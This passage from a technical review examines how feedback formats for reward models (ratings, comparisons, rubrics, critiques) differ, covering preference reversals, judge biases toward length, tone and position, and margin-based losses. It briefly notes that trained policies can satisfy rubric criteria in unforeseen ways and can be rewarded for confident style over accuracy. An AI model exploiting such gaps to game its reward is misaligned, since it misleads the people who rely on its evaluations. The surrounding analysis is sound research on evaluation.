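Omissions do more damage in a rubric, because a missing criterion has a weight of zero. If the *Frankenstein* rubric omits the year, A scores 1.0/1.3, or 0.77, and B scores 1. A policy trained on this rubric would learn to add background and would not be rewarded for getting the date right. Policies can also satisfy criteria in ways that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that rubrics need to stay useful for responses from future models, and that researchers have rarely tested whether they do.

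A written rubric may also leave out its author's intentions. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics for grading students' short answers. For one dataset, the human rubrics focused on the number of scientific questions a student raised, while the model's rubrics emphasised depth of understanding. Grading with the model's rubrics was less accurate in most settings, although their criteria sound reasonable.

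### Errors in converting words to labels

A comparison can be used directly in a training loss, but a critique usually needs a language model to interpret it, and that model makes mistakes. When three volunteers checked a sample of RLBFF's principles against the original feedback, the majority agreed with 88.9% of them. If human feedback were right 90% of the time, and conversion kept each judgment 88.9% of the time and reversed it otherwise, regardless of whether it was right, 81% of the resulting labels would be right. Conversion also discards detail, as when "B gives 1831" becomes "accuracy of information: no", which doesn't identify the false statement.

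The judge that Wang, Wang and colleagues used to compare critiques agreed with their own labels in 86% of cases, but they tested it on only 49 cases. Agreement was 49% when they simply asked the same model whether a critique was sound, so the judge needed the human critique. The judge's errors matter more than their rate suggests because one language model usually converts the whole dataset. Its mistakes are therefore likely to follow a pattern and produce systematic bias, which more critiques won't remove.

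Judges can also misapply a correct rubric, which helps explain why accuracy on RubricBench reached only about 85% even with human criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B failed this requirement, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better.

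## Whether different formats reveal the same preference

The arguments for each format mostly assume that an annotator already prefers one response and that formats differ in how much of this preference they record. If so, ratings and comparisons are noisy measurements of the same preference, and a developer can choose between them on noise and cost. But an annotator may have no settled view until asked, and "how good is this?" may bring different qualities to mind than "which is better?" The choice of format would then partly determine which preference the reward model learns, and collecting more data wouldn't make the formats agree.

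### The same responses, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise choices on 500 pairs of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Following the same guidelines, one group of Mechanical Turk workers rated each answer alone from 1 to 7, and another group saw the two answers together and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments per item and turned the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as a tie. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, its ratings and choices disagreed on 58%. The figure for GPT-4 was 50%.

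The table shows how the human judgments split, as percentages of all pairs.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In most disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other gives a winner. This happens in 45.0% of all pairs. The two formats give opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the 41.5% in which both give a winner.

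Some of the ties probably come from how the researchers processed the data. Bansal and colleagues rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement between annotators. If they did the same here, averages of 5.3 and 4.7 would count as a tie. GPT-3.5 also produced many ties by giving most answers a 5 or 6. In comparisons, the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers. Such a tie may still mean that the answers are close, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that such changes are concentrated in pairs of similar quality.

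The two formats agreed only slightly more often than chance. If their verdicts were independent, they would match on about 33% of pairs, given how often each format produced each verdict (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371). They actually matched on 40.6%. For GPT-3.5, the expected rate is 38% and the actual rate is 42%.

More recent LLM judges also produce many ties when they rate, but they may reverse themselves much less often. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs in which one response used a user's personal history appropriately and the other did not. Separate ratings from 1 to 5 favoured the right response in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they favoured the wrong one in about 1%. Comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. These pairs have a correct answer by design, which makes them easier than ordinary pairs of chatbot responses. Ties don't always explain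 the whole gap between ratings and comparisons. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark of judges for web development, removing the tied pairs raised every judge's agreement with the reference labels, but comparisons still did clearly better than separate grading.

### How much is ordinary disagreement?

People also disagree with one another within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and the comparisons agree about 63% of the time, since they match fully in 40.6% of cases and only one of them gives a tie in another 45.0%. So switching formats seems to cause about as much disagreement as replacing a group's majority with one other person's judgment in the same format.

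The two figures are not quite equivalent. Each format's verdict combines three people's judgments, so it should be less noisy than one person's, and two such verdicts should agree more often than two individual judgments if they measure the same preference. Format may still have an effect, but a much smaller one than the 59% suggests. The raters and the comparers were also different people, so differences in taste between the two groups count as disagreement between formats. A second, independent round of ratings would have shown how often two sets of ratings disagree, but the experiment didn't include one.

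Noise alone could produce the observed rate of reversals. Suppose an annotator identifies the better response 70% of the time in either format. A majority of three is then right with probability $3(0.7)^2 - 2(0.7)^3 = 0.784$, and two independent majorities pick opposite winners with probability $2 \times 0.784 \times 0.216$, or 34%, which is the reversal rate in the human data. The pairs with opposite winners also had smaller rating gaps on average (1.28 points, against 1.58 when the formats agreed), as expected if noise mattered most for close pairs.

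### Each reward model did better in its own format

The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by noise. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's selections than for a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

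| Format of the human judgments | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings when the results are judged by comparisons, but the advantage disappears when they are judged by ratings. Random errors in the labels should make a reward model worse by either measure, so this suggests that each format consistently leads judges to favour certain qualities. The training labels came from GPT-3.5 and the final judgments from people, so both would have to share this tendency to some extent.

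The human evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings is well within sampling error, and even the 5.9-point lead for comparisons is only about two standard errors. The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different network for the reward models. The model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by ratings, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when judged by comparisons. But GPT-3.5 also provided the training labels, so the reward models may have learned quirks of how it answers in each format.

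The training loss doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and used the same loss for both datasets, training on the converted ratings still gave better results when judged by ratings (46% to 42%) and worse results when judged by comparisons (45% to 47.3%).

Researchers who claim that one format trains better reward models therefore have to say how they measured "better". The usual accuracy test consists of comparisons, so it may favour reward models trained on comparisons. A fairer test would use both formats, or an outcome that depends on neither, such as whether code runs or a user's problem gets solved.

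### Judging alone and side by side

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) offers a possible explanation for such reversals, which is that qualities that are hard to judge alone gain weight when people see the options side by side. Students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but when each student saw only one, offers were higher for the intact one. Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

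To test this, he asked 202 students to price two CD players. One had better sound but held only five discs, while the other held 20. The sound measure was an unfamiliar distortion percentage, so half the students also learned the best and worst values on the market. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

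| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range of distortion known | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range of distortion known | $222 | $177 |

One extra sentence of information removed the reversal. The students offered a price in every condition, so the way they answered can't have caused the reversal.

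The same idea could explain why separate ratings produce so many ties. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an invented exam. Students who were told nothing about the exam gave an average rating of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. An annotator who doesn't know how good a model's answers usually are is in a similar position to the students who knew nothing about the exam.

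In the *Frankenstein* example, an annotator who sees only B can easily judge its confident tone but not its date, because 1831 looks plausible. When the annotator also sees A's date of 1818, the contradiction is obvious and may prompt them to check. But comparison could also give weight to less important features. A four-paragraph answer that seems normal by itself may seem impressively thorough beside a one-line answer. Side-by-side judgments are therefore not always closer to what people would want on reflection.

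Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both answers side by side. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as comparisons did, even though both sets of ratings used the same scale. Without a repeat of the separate ratings, it's unclear how much of this disagreement was noise. Choices and ratings can also disagree when people see all the options together. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw several microwave ovens together. Those asked to choose preferred cheaper models such as a $139 Goldstar, while those asked to rate how likely they were to buy each oven favoured more expensive ones such as a $179 Panasonic.

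Annotators' written explanations suggest that rating and comparing can draw attention to different faults. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed strict rules, and neither answer contained a blank. People who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules and gave them typical scores of 4 and 2. Of the three who compared them, two preferred the lower-rated answer, and one of these explained that it made "a riddle out of it" while the other answer was boring. When both answers break the central rule, that failure doesn't help an annotator choose between them, so the annotator can end up choosing by style. This is only one example, and the paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which people reward dense answers when rating and accuracy when comparing.

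### Changing only the question

Wording can change the labels even when the format stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple game. A van drives across a grid, collecting coins and losing points for each move, and earns a large reward at its destination. The participants then compared short stretches of driving. One stretch might have the higher score so far because it passes a coin, while another reflects better decisions because it heads for the destination.

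The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In separate experiments, the researchers trained people to judge by one of the two standards, or showed them the relevant number next to each path. The table shows how often people's choices matched each standard, with the control group's figure first.

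| Change | Score so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Relevant number displayed | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Rewording the question moved choices ten points towards the score so far but did not move them towards the other standard, which people already tended to follow. Training had larger effects, but the trained groups were also asked a question that named the quantity to compare. In a version of the game with random events, one reworded question significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

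The experiments on wording and training had only nine or ten people per group. Each person gave about 50 labels, but the significance tests treated every label as a separate observation, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. The task is also very different from judging chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they studied largely coincide when a model gives a single response, and they expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks.

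Neither side of the dispute fully explains these results. The participants knew the scoring rules, so they had the same goal for every question. But the questions were about different aspects of that goal, and each could have its own correct answer. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Ratings and comparisons could likewise disagree without either being wrong, if annotators rate an answer by whether it is acceptable but compare answers by which one they would rather have.

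### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more radically, in *Position*, that many labels don't reflect any settled preference. They draw on 1960s survey research, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They distinguish among genuine preferences, answers from annotators who have no view, views that annotators construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and task errors.

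The same person can give nearly the same thing very different ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, a person's two ratings of nearly the same thing differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful prompts, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

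Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt and response were identical. They attributed 57% to the absence of a preference and 32% to a preference constructed on the spot. But they selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the percentages don't apply to labels in general. The classification also relied on judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, and a careless click on a greeting would look the same as having no view. In PluriHarms, 71% of the ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other. The evidence shows that unstable labels are common, but not that they are the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

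### Can averaging and better instructions restore agreement?

The obvious reply is that unstable labels are noise, which averages out, and that clear instructions remove much of the rest. Averaging would also help settle the dispute. If annotators are right 70% of the time in both formats and their errors are independent, reversals should become rare as each format gets more annotators:

| Annotators per format | Expected reversals |
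|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 9 | 18% |
| 25 | 3% |

The decline would be slower in practice, because some pairs are so close that annotators do little better than guess. But if the question changes the preference, the rate should level off well above zero even for pairs annotators find easy. Bansal and colleagues had only four judgments per item in each format, too few to tell these possibilities apart.

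Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging can fail because the instability is not symmetrical. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also haven't tested whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

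The evidence for better instructions is stronger. Telling students the range of distortion values removed the reversal for CD players. The equivalent for ratings would be to show annotators examples of very good and very bad answers. Careful procedures may also explain why ratings and preferences correlate at 0.90 in HelpSteer2, where annotators rated both responses in turn under detailed guidelines.

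But instructions can lead annotators to apply the same standard even when they only partly accept it. In the driving game, people trained to choose the higher score so far rated their agreement with that rule 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to judge the quality of decisions rated theirs 6.3. Yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time.

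## Which biases each format lets in

Side-by-side judging could reduce bias or add to it. In the *Frankenstein* example, seeing both answers can help a judge notice B's wrong date, but it can also make B's length and confidence more noticeable. Researchers have tested this mostly on LLM judges, which can judge thousands of rewritten responses cheaply. They have much less evidence about people, and LLM judges may have biases that people don't share.

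### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant changes to a response affect comparisons more than ratings. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions, and recorded which answer each of four LLM judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. The judges then evaluated the pair again, either by comparing the answers in both orders, with a tie option, or by rating each one from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the preference flipped, averaged over the three kinds of rewrite.

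| Judge | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Overall, about 35% of comparisons flipped, against 9% of ratings, and larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. The three kinds of rewrite had almost identical effects on comparisons (34.9% to 35.5%), which is a little suspicious because assertiveness and flattery are very different. The study had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the flips may have happened because the new version was better written.

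They also tested pairs of equal quality. They wrote 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and checked with a program that the responses followed all of them. They then asked the judges to assess only the formatting, so the correct result was a tie. Ratings of the original and rewritten versions tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, and the judges tended to choose the rewritten version.

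In a final experiment, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six chatbots more assertive, then re-ranked all six. The three rose sharply when Llama 3.3 70B compared answers and moved less when it rated them.

All four judges were open models released in 2024. The researchers left out GPT models because they had used them to write and edit the responses, and because those models strongly favoured one position in comparisons.

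### Robustness or insensitivity

Ratings could resist irrelevant changes simply because the scale is coarse. Suppose a confident tone makes a response seem 0.3 points better to a judge who gives only whole-number ratings. If the judge's impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the tone changes the rating 30% of the time, and the two versions tie the other 70%. In a forced comparison, the same judge with the same bias would choose the confident version every time.

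A real improvement worth 0.3 points would also leave 70% of the ratings unchanged. If judges notice neither tone nor differences in quality, the rating format is insensitive. It is robust only if they ignore tone and still notice differences in quality.

Rounding doesn't protect a reward model from the bias. Averaged over many responses, the confident versions still get ratings 0.3 points higher, and a regression reward model can learn this difference. The comparisons unanimously favor the confident versions, so the Bradley-Terry loss puts no limit on the margin, and a slight preference for confidence can become a large difference in reward.

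Ties in ratings hide real differences. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had two LLM judges rate responses from 1 to 9 and took the most likely score as the rating. GPT-4o gave tied ratings to 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, and Llama 3.1 8B to 35%. When the researchers instead averaged all nine scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the correct response had the higher average in about 70% of the tied pairs. A 99-point scale did not reliably reduce ties. Llama's fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%.

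Tripathi and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Two such averages would rarely be exactly equal, so the very high tie rates suggest that either the researchers rounded the averages or the judges put nearly all the probability on one score.

The tests with responses of unequal quality are better evidence of robustness. One response followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the tone was unchanged, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually identified the better response in both comparisons and ratings, especially when the other broke more instructions. When the worse response was made more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if it broke one or two instructions. Ratings stayed about as accurate as before. The ratings were therefore sensitive to broken instructions but largely unaffected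 by tone.

But a broken instruction is an obvious fault that may lower a rating by a full point or more on a seven-point scale. The tests don't show whether ratings can also capture subtle differences in reasoning or clarity, and assertiveness was the only distraction they included.

### Adversarial pairs and ordinary pairs

Earlier results suggest that the better format depends on whether the response with the more appealing style is also the better response. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the user asked, and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench with 1,131 human judgments. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

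| Judge | Adversarial, ratings | Adversarial, comparisons | Ordinary, ratings | Ordinary, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Ratings did better on the adversarial pairs, and comparisons did better on the ordinary ones. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, so ties from a coarse scale probably don't explain the result. On the ordinary pairs they used the single score the judge wrote, which probably made ratings look worse than averaging would have. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used averages on MT-Bench pairs where the human annotators were unanimous, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time with ratings and 86% with comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged ratings were slightly better than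 comparisons.

These judges are now old, and the format made only a two-point difference on adversarial pairs for GPT-4o, the strongest of them. Newer judges can still do poorly when the worse response has the better style, as GPT-5.1 did on RubricBench without a rubric. RubricBench did not test whether separate ratings would have helped.

Judges often notice a flaw but choose the flawed response anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. On the adversarial pairs, having the judge analyse each response alone before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78%, the same as with ratings. Asking for an analysis of each response while both were visible raised it only to 69%. The lower accuracy of comparisons therefore seems to come more from reading the responses together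 than from having to name a winner. On ordinary pairs, separate analysis made no difference for GPT-4o and lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by three points.

### Unstable winners between near-equal scores

Comparisons can also produce a winner when a judge has almost no preference. Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses, repeating every comparison and every rating 50 times. The judges usually named a winner, although the average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority, and on one pair 56% went against it.

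Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate the evidence for a difference in quality. This is plausible for the unstable pairs, but each judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight of the 29 pairs. Both responses had average ratings above 9, so the scale left little room to separate them. The stable verdicts may reflect a real difference that the ratings missed or a consistent preference for some style, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

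The ratings were also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repeated ratings of the same response. If two responses differ by 0.19 to 0.36 points on average and the noise is roughly normal, a single rating of each would put them in the wrong order 34% to 41% of the time, ignoring ties from rounding. Single comparisons were more consistent.

Unstable winners are mostly label noise, so repeating the comparison helps. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 11 comparisons matched the majority verdict from 50 about 95% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero also cut the share of minority verdicts, to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But a zero temperature may just make a judge repeat the same arbitrary choice, which turns noise into a consistent error.

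Comparisons can also contradict one another in a way that separate ratings can't. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare three responses in pairs, 8% to 11% of the results did not fit any consistent order.

### Position and order

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, and LLM judges have it to different degrees. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o mini favoured the response labelled A in 72% of pairs and GPT-4.1 mini in 59%, which is not significantly different from 50%. But every response A came from GPT-4o mini, so it may have been favouring its own writing.

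Showing each pair in both orders cancels position bias. Biases toward length or tone remain, because swapping the order doesn't change the responses themselves. A judge who prefers long answers will choose the longer one in either order.

Rating one response at a time avoids this problem but can introduce a bias toward scores in certain positions on the rating scale. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by rotating the order of the five score descriptions in each scale. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS 120B was close to even.

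Reordering the rating scale changed the top-rated response on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, the order of the qualities also affected the scores. Averaging ratings over a few random orders removed most of the error for strongly biased judges.

### Confident errors in human ratings

People also overlook mistakes in confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different styles and asked crowdworkers to check the answers for errors, looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked some of the answers carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

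| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates are imprecise, but the gap for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance.

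The crowdworkers were answering a specific yes-or-no question, "Is the response factually incorrect?", much like a criterion in a rubric. So naming a criterion doesn't stop tone from affecting the judgment unless the annotator also checks the facts.

People's ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. That could mean that people reward assertiveness or that better answers sound more assertive. Ratings also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

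The order of the questions also affected overall ratings, which followed the errors more closely when the same person had checked for errors first. This could help a developer who wants annotators to think about errors, but the checklist then influences what the overall rating measures.

Hosking and colleagues collected a separate rating for each answer but showed annotators two answers at a time. Their results therefore show that an assertive tone can bias ratings, but not whether it would bias comparisons more or less.

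### Formatting and length in human votes

The largest recent set of evidence on human comparisons comes from compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes with a clear winner. They added differences in presentation to a Bradley-Terry model that already accounted for which models wrote the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in each feature was associated with the following changes in the odds of winning:

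| Feature | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |

These effects are modest. Between two otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds raise one answer's share of votes from 50% to 52.6%. Position had no visible effect, since the model in the first position won 49.94% of the time. Individual users may still have leaned in opposite directions, but there was no shared tendency that would mislead a reward model.

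The association with bold text was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting (3.1%, against 15.8% after one message). People may rely less on appearance once they have used an answer. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The votes can't show whether presentation swayed people or whether better answers also had better presentation. Adjusting for formatting did not bring the arena's ranking of models closer to rankings based on tests of ability, which it should have done if formatting were purely a distraction. The correlation with one broad index of model capabilities was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, a difference well within the margin of error.

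LLM judges may prefer formatting much more strongly than people do. In a small experiment in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the markdown-formatted version in 57% of their judgments on 30 pairs, while four of five LLM judges chose it almost every time. One of the two people was the first author, so this is weak evidence about human taste.

### An experiment with lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two formats with 51 lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers alternated between comparing answers on some tasks and scoring each answer with an expert-written rubric on others.

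The lawyers put the better answer first in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored answers with a rubric, they gave the better answer the higher score in 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. Going by these figures alone, seeing answers side by side made the lawyers' judgments more accurate.

But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs, with the worse answer regenerated to be longer than the better one. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

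The researchers split the original advantage into a part $L$ that depends on length and a part $Q$ that doesn't:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. With length balanced, the better answer would win about 57% of the time, a little above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two percentages come from different sets of pairs, and the 95% interval for $Q$ runs from 0.007 to 0.132.

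This calculation assumes that regenerating an answer changes nothing else that matters. But a longer legal analysis may cover more issues, so some of the shift towards the longer answers could be justified. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy each criterion, so length may have raised rubric scores as well.

The rubric results look more like insensitivity than robustness. On about three quarters of individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same score. The lawyers may have missed differences, or the rubrics may not have covered the qualities the researchers varied. In either case, a rubric that barely separates good answers from worse ones is of little use, even if length doesn't affect its scores.

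Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics may also leave out qualities that lawyers recognise but find hard to list, such as persuasive force, though their experiment can't separate this explanation from poorly chosen criteria. Critiques could similarly favour whatever is easy to name, since a wrong date takes one sentence to point out but an awkward argument may take a paragraph to explain.

### Biases by format

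The table combines these results with the evidence on scale use from the earlier comparisons of annotators. "Humans" and "LLM judges" mean a study has found the bias in that group, though some of the preference for longer responses may be justified. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect the bias, but none of the studies covered here tested it directly.

| Bias | Ratings | Comparisons | Rankings | Critiques and rubrics |
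|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a response among others | Absent if annotators see one response at a time | LLM judges; not found in French arena votes | Argued | Argued, if annotators see several responses |
| Length and tone | Humans and LLM judges | Humans (length) and LLM judges | Argued | Humans (tone, in yes-or-no checks) |
| Scale use, such as strictness | Humans and LLM judges | Humans (use of ties and of graded scales) | Absent without ties | Argued (how strictly to apply a criterion) |
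| Order of presentation of questions, qualities or scores | Humans and LLM judges | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Ease of naming a fault or quality | Absent if annotators give no reasons | Absent if annotators give no reasons | Absent if annotators give no reasons | Argued |

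## Reward models trained on matched data

Studies that compare elicitation formats often change something else too. Bansal and colleagues, for example, used different people for the ratings and the comparisons. If the format itself matters, reward models should still differ when the same annotators judge the same responses in both formats.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released data that allow this test. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They first rated both responses on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. They then called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote a justification. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

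The annotators agreed only moderately on the graded comparisons, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three judgments and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because the annotators had leaned in different directions. This left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, much of the final agreement comes from discarding data on which the annotators disagreed.

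Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, so the two formats recorded largely the same information. But annotators compared the responses just after rating both, and few people would contradict a rating they had just given. The data are therefore better suited to testing what reward models learn from each kind of label than to testing whether the two questions lead annotators to consider different qualities.

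Among pairs of responses with the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences. Some of the agreement could be chance, because annotators had to pick a winner. If each annotator tossed a coin to decide which response to call slightly better, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. At least three of four would agree 62.5% of the time, and at least three of five would always agree. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they saw no other difference, so some of the agreement may reflect this rule.

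### Margin and scaled losses

Wang and colleagues tested two losses that use the strength of each preference, which the plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores. Let $d$ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, and the new scaled loss are

$$L_{margin} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad L_{scaled} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

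With the margin loss, a stronger preference requires a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the training data. The table shows both losses for three predictions.

| Reward gap $d$ | Strength $m$ | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 (right) | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
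| −3 (wrong) | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the reward model orders the pair correctly, but the gap between its rewards is smaller than the annotators' label implies. The margin loss penalises this heavily because it equates one step on the annotators' scale with one unit of reward. The scaled loss does not equate the two, and its penalties are largest for pairs in the wrong order.

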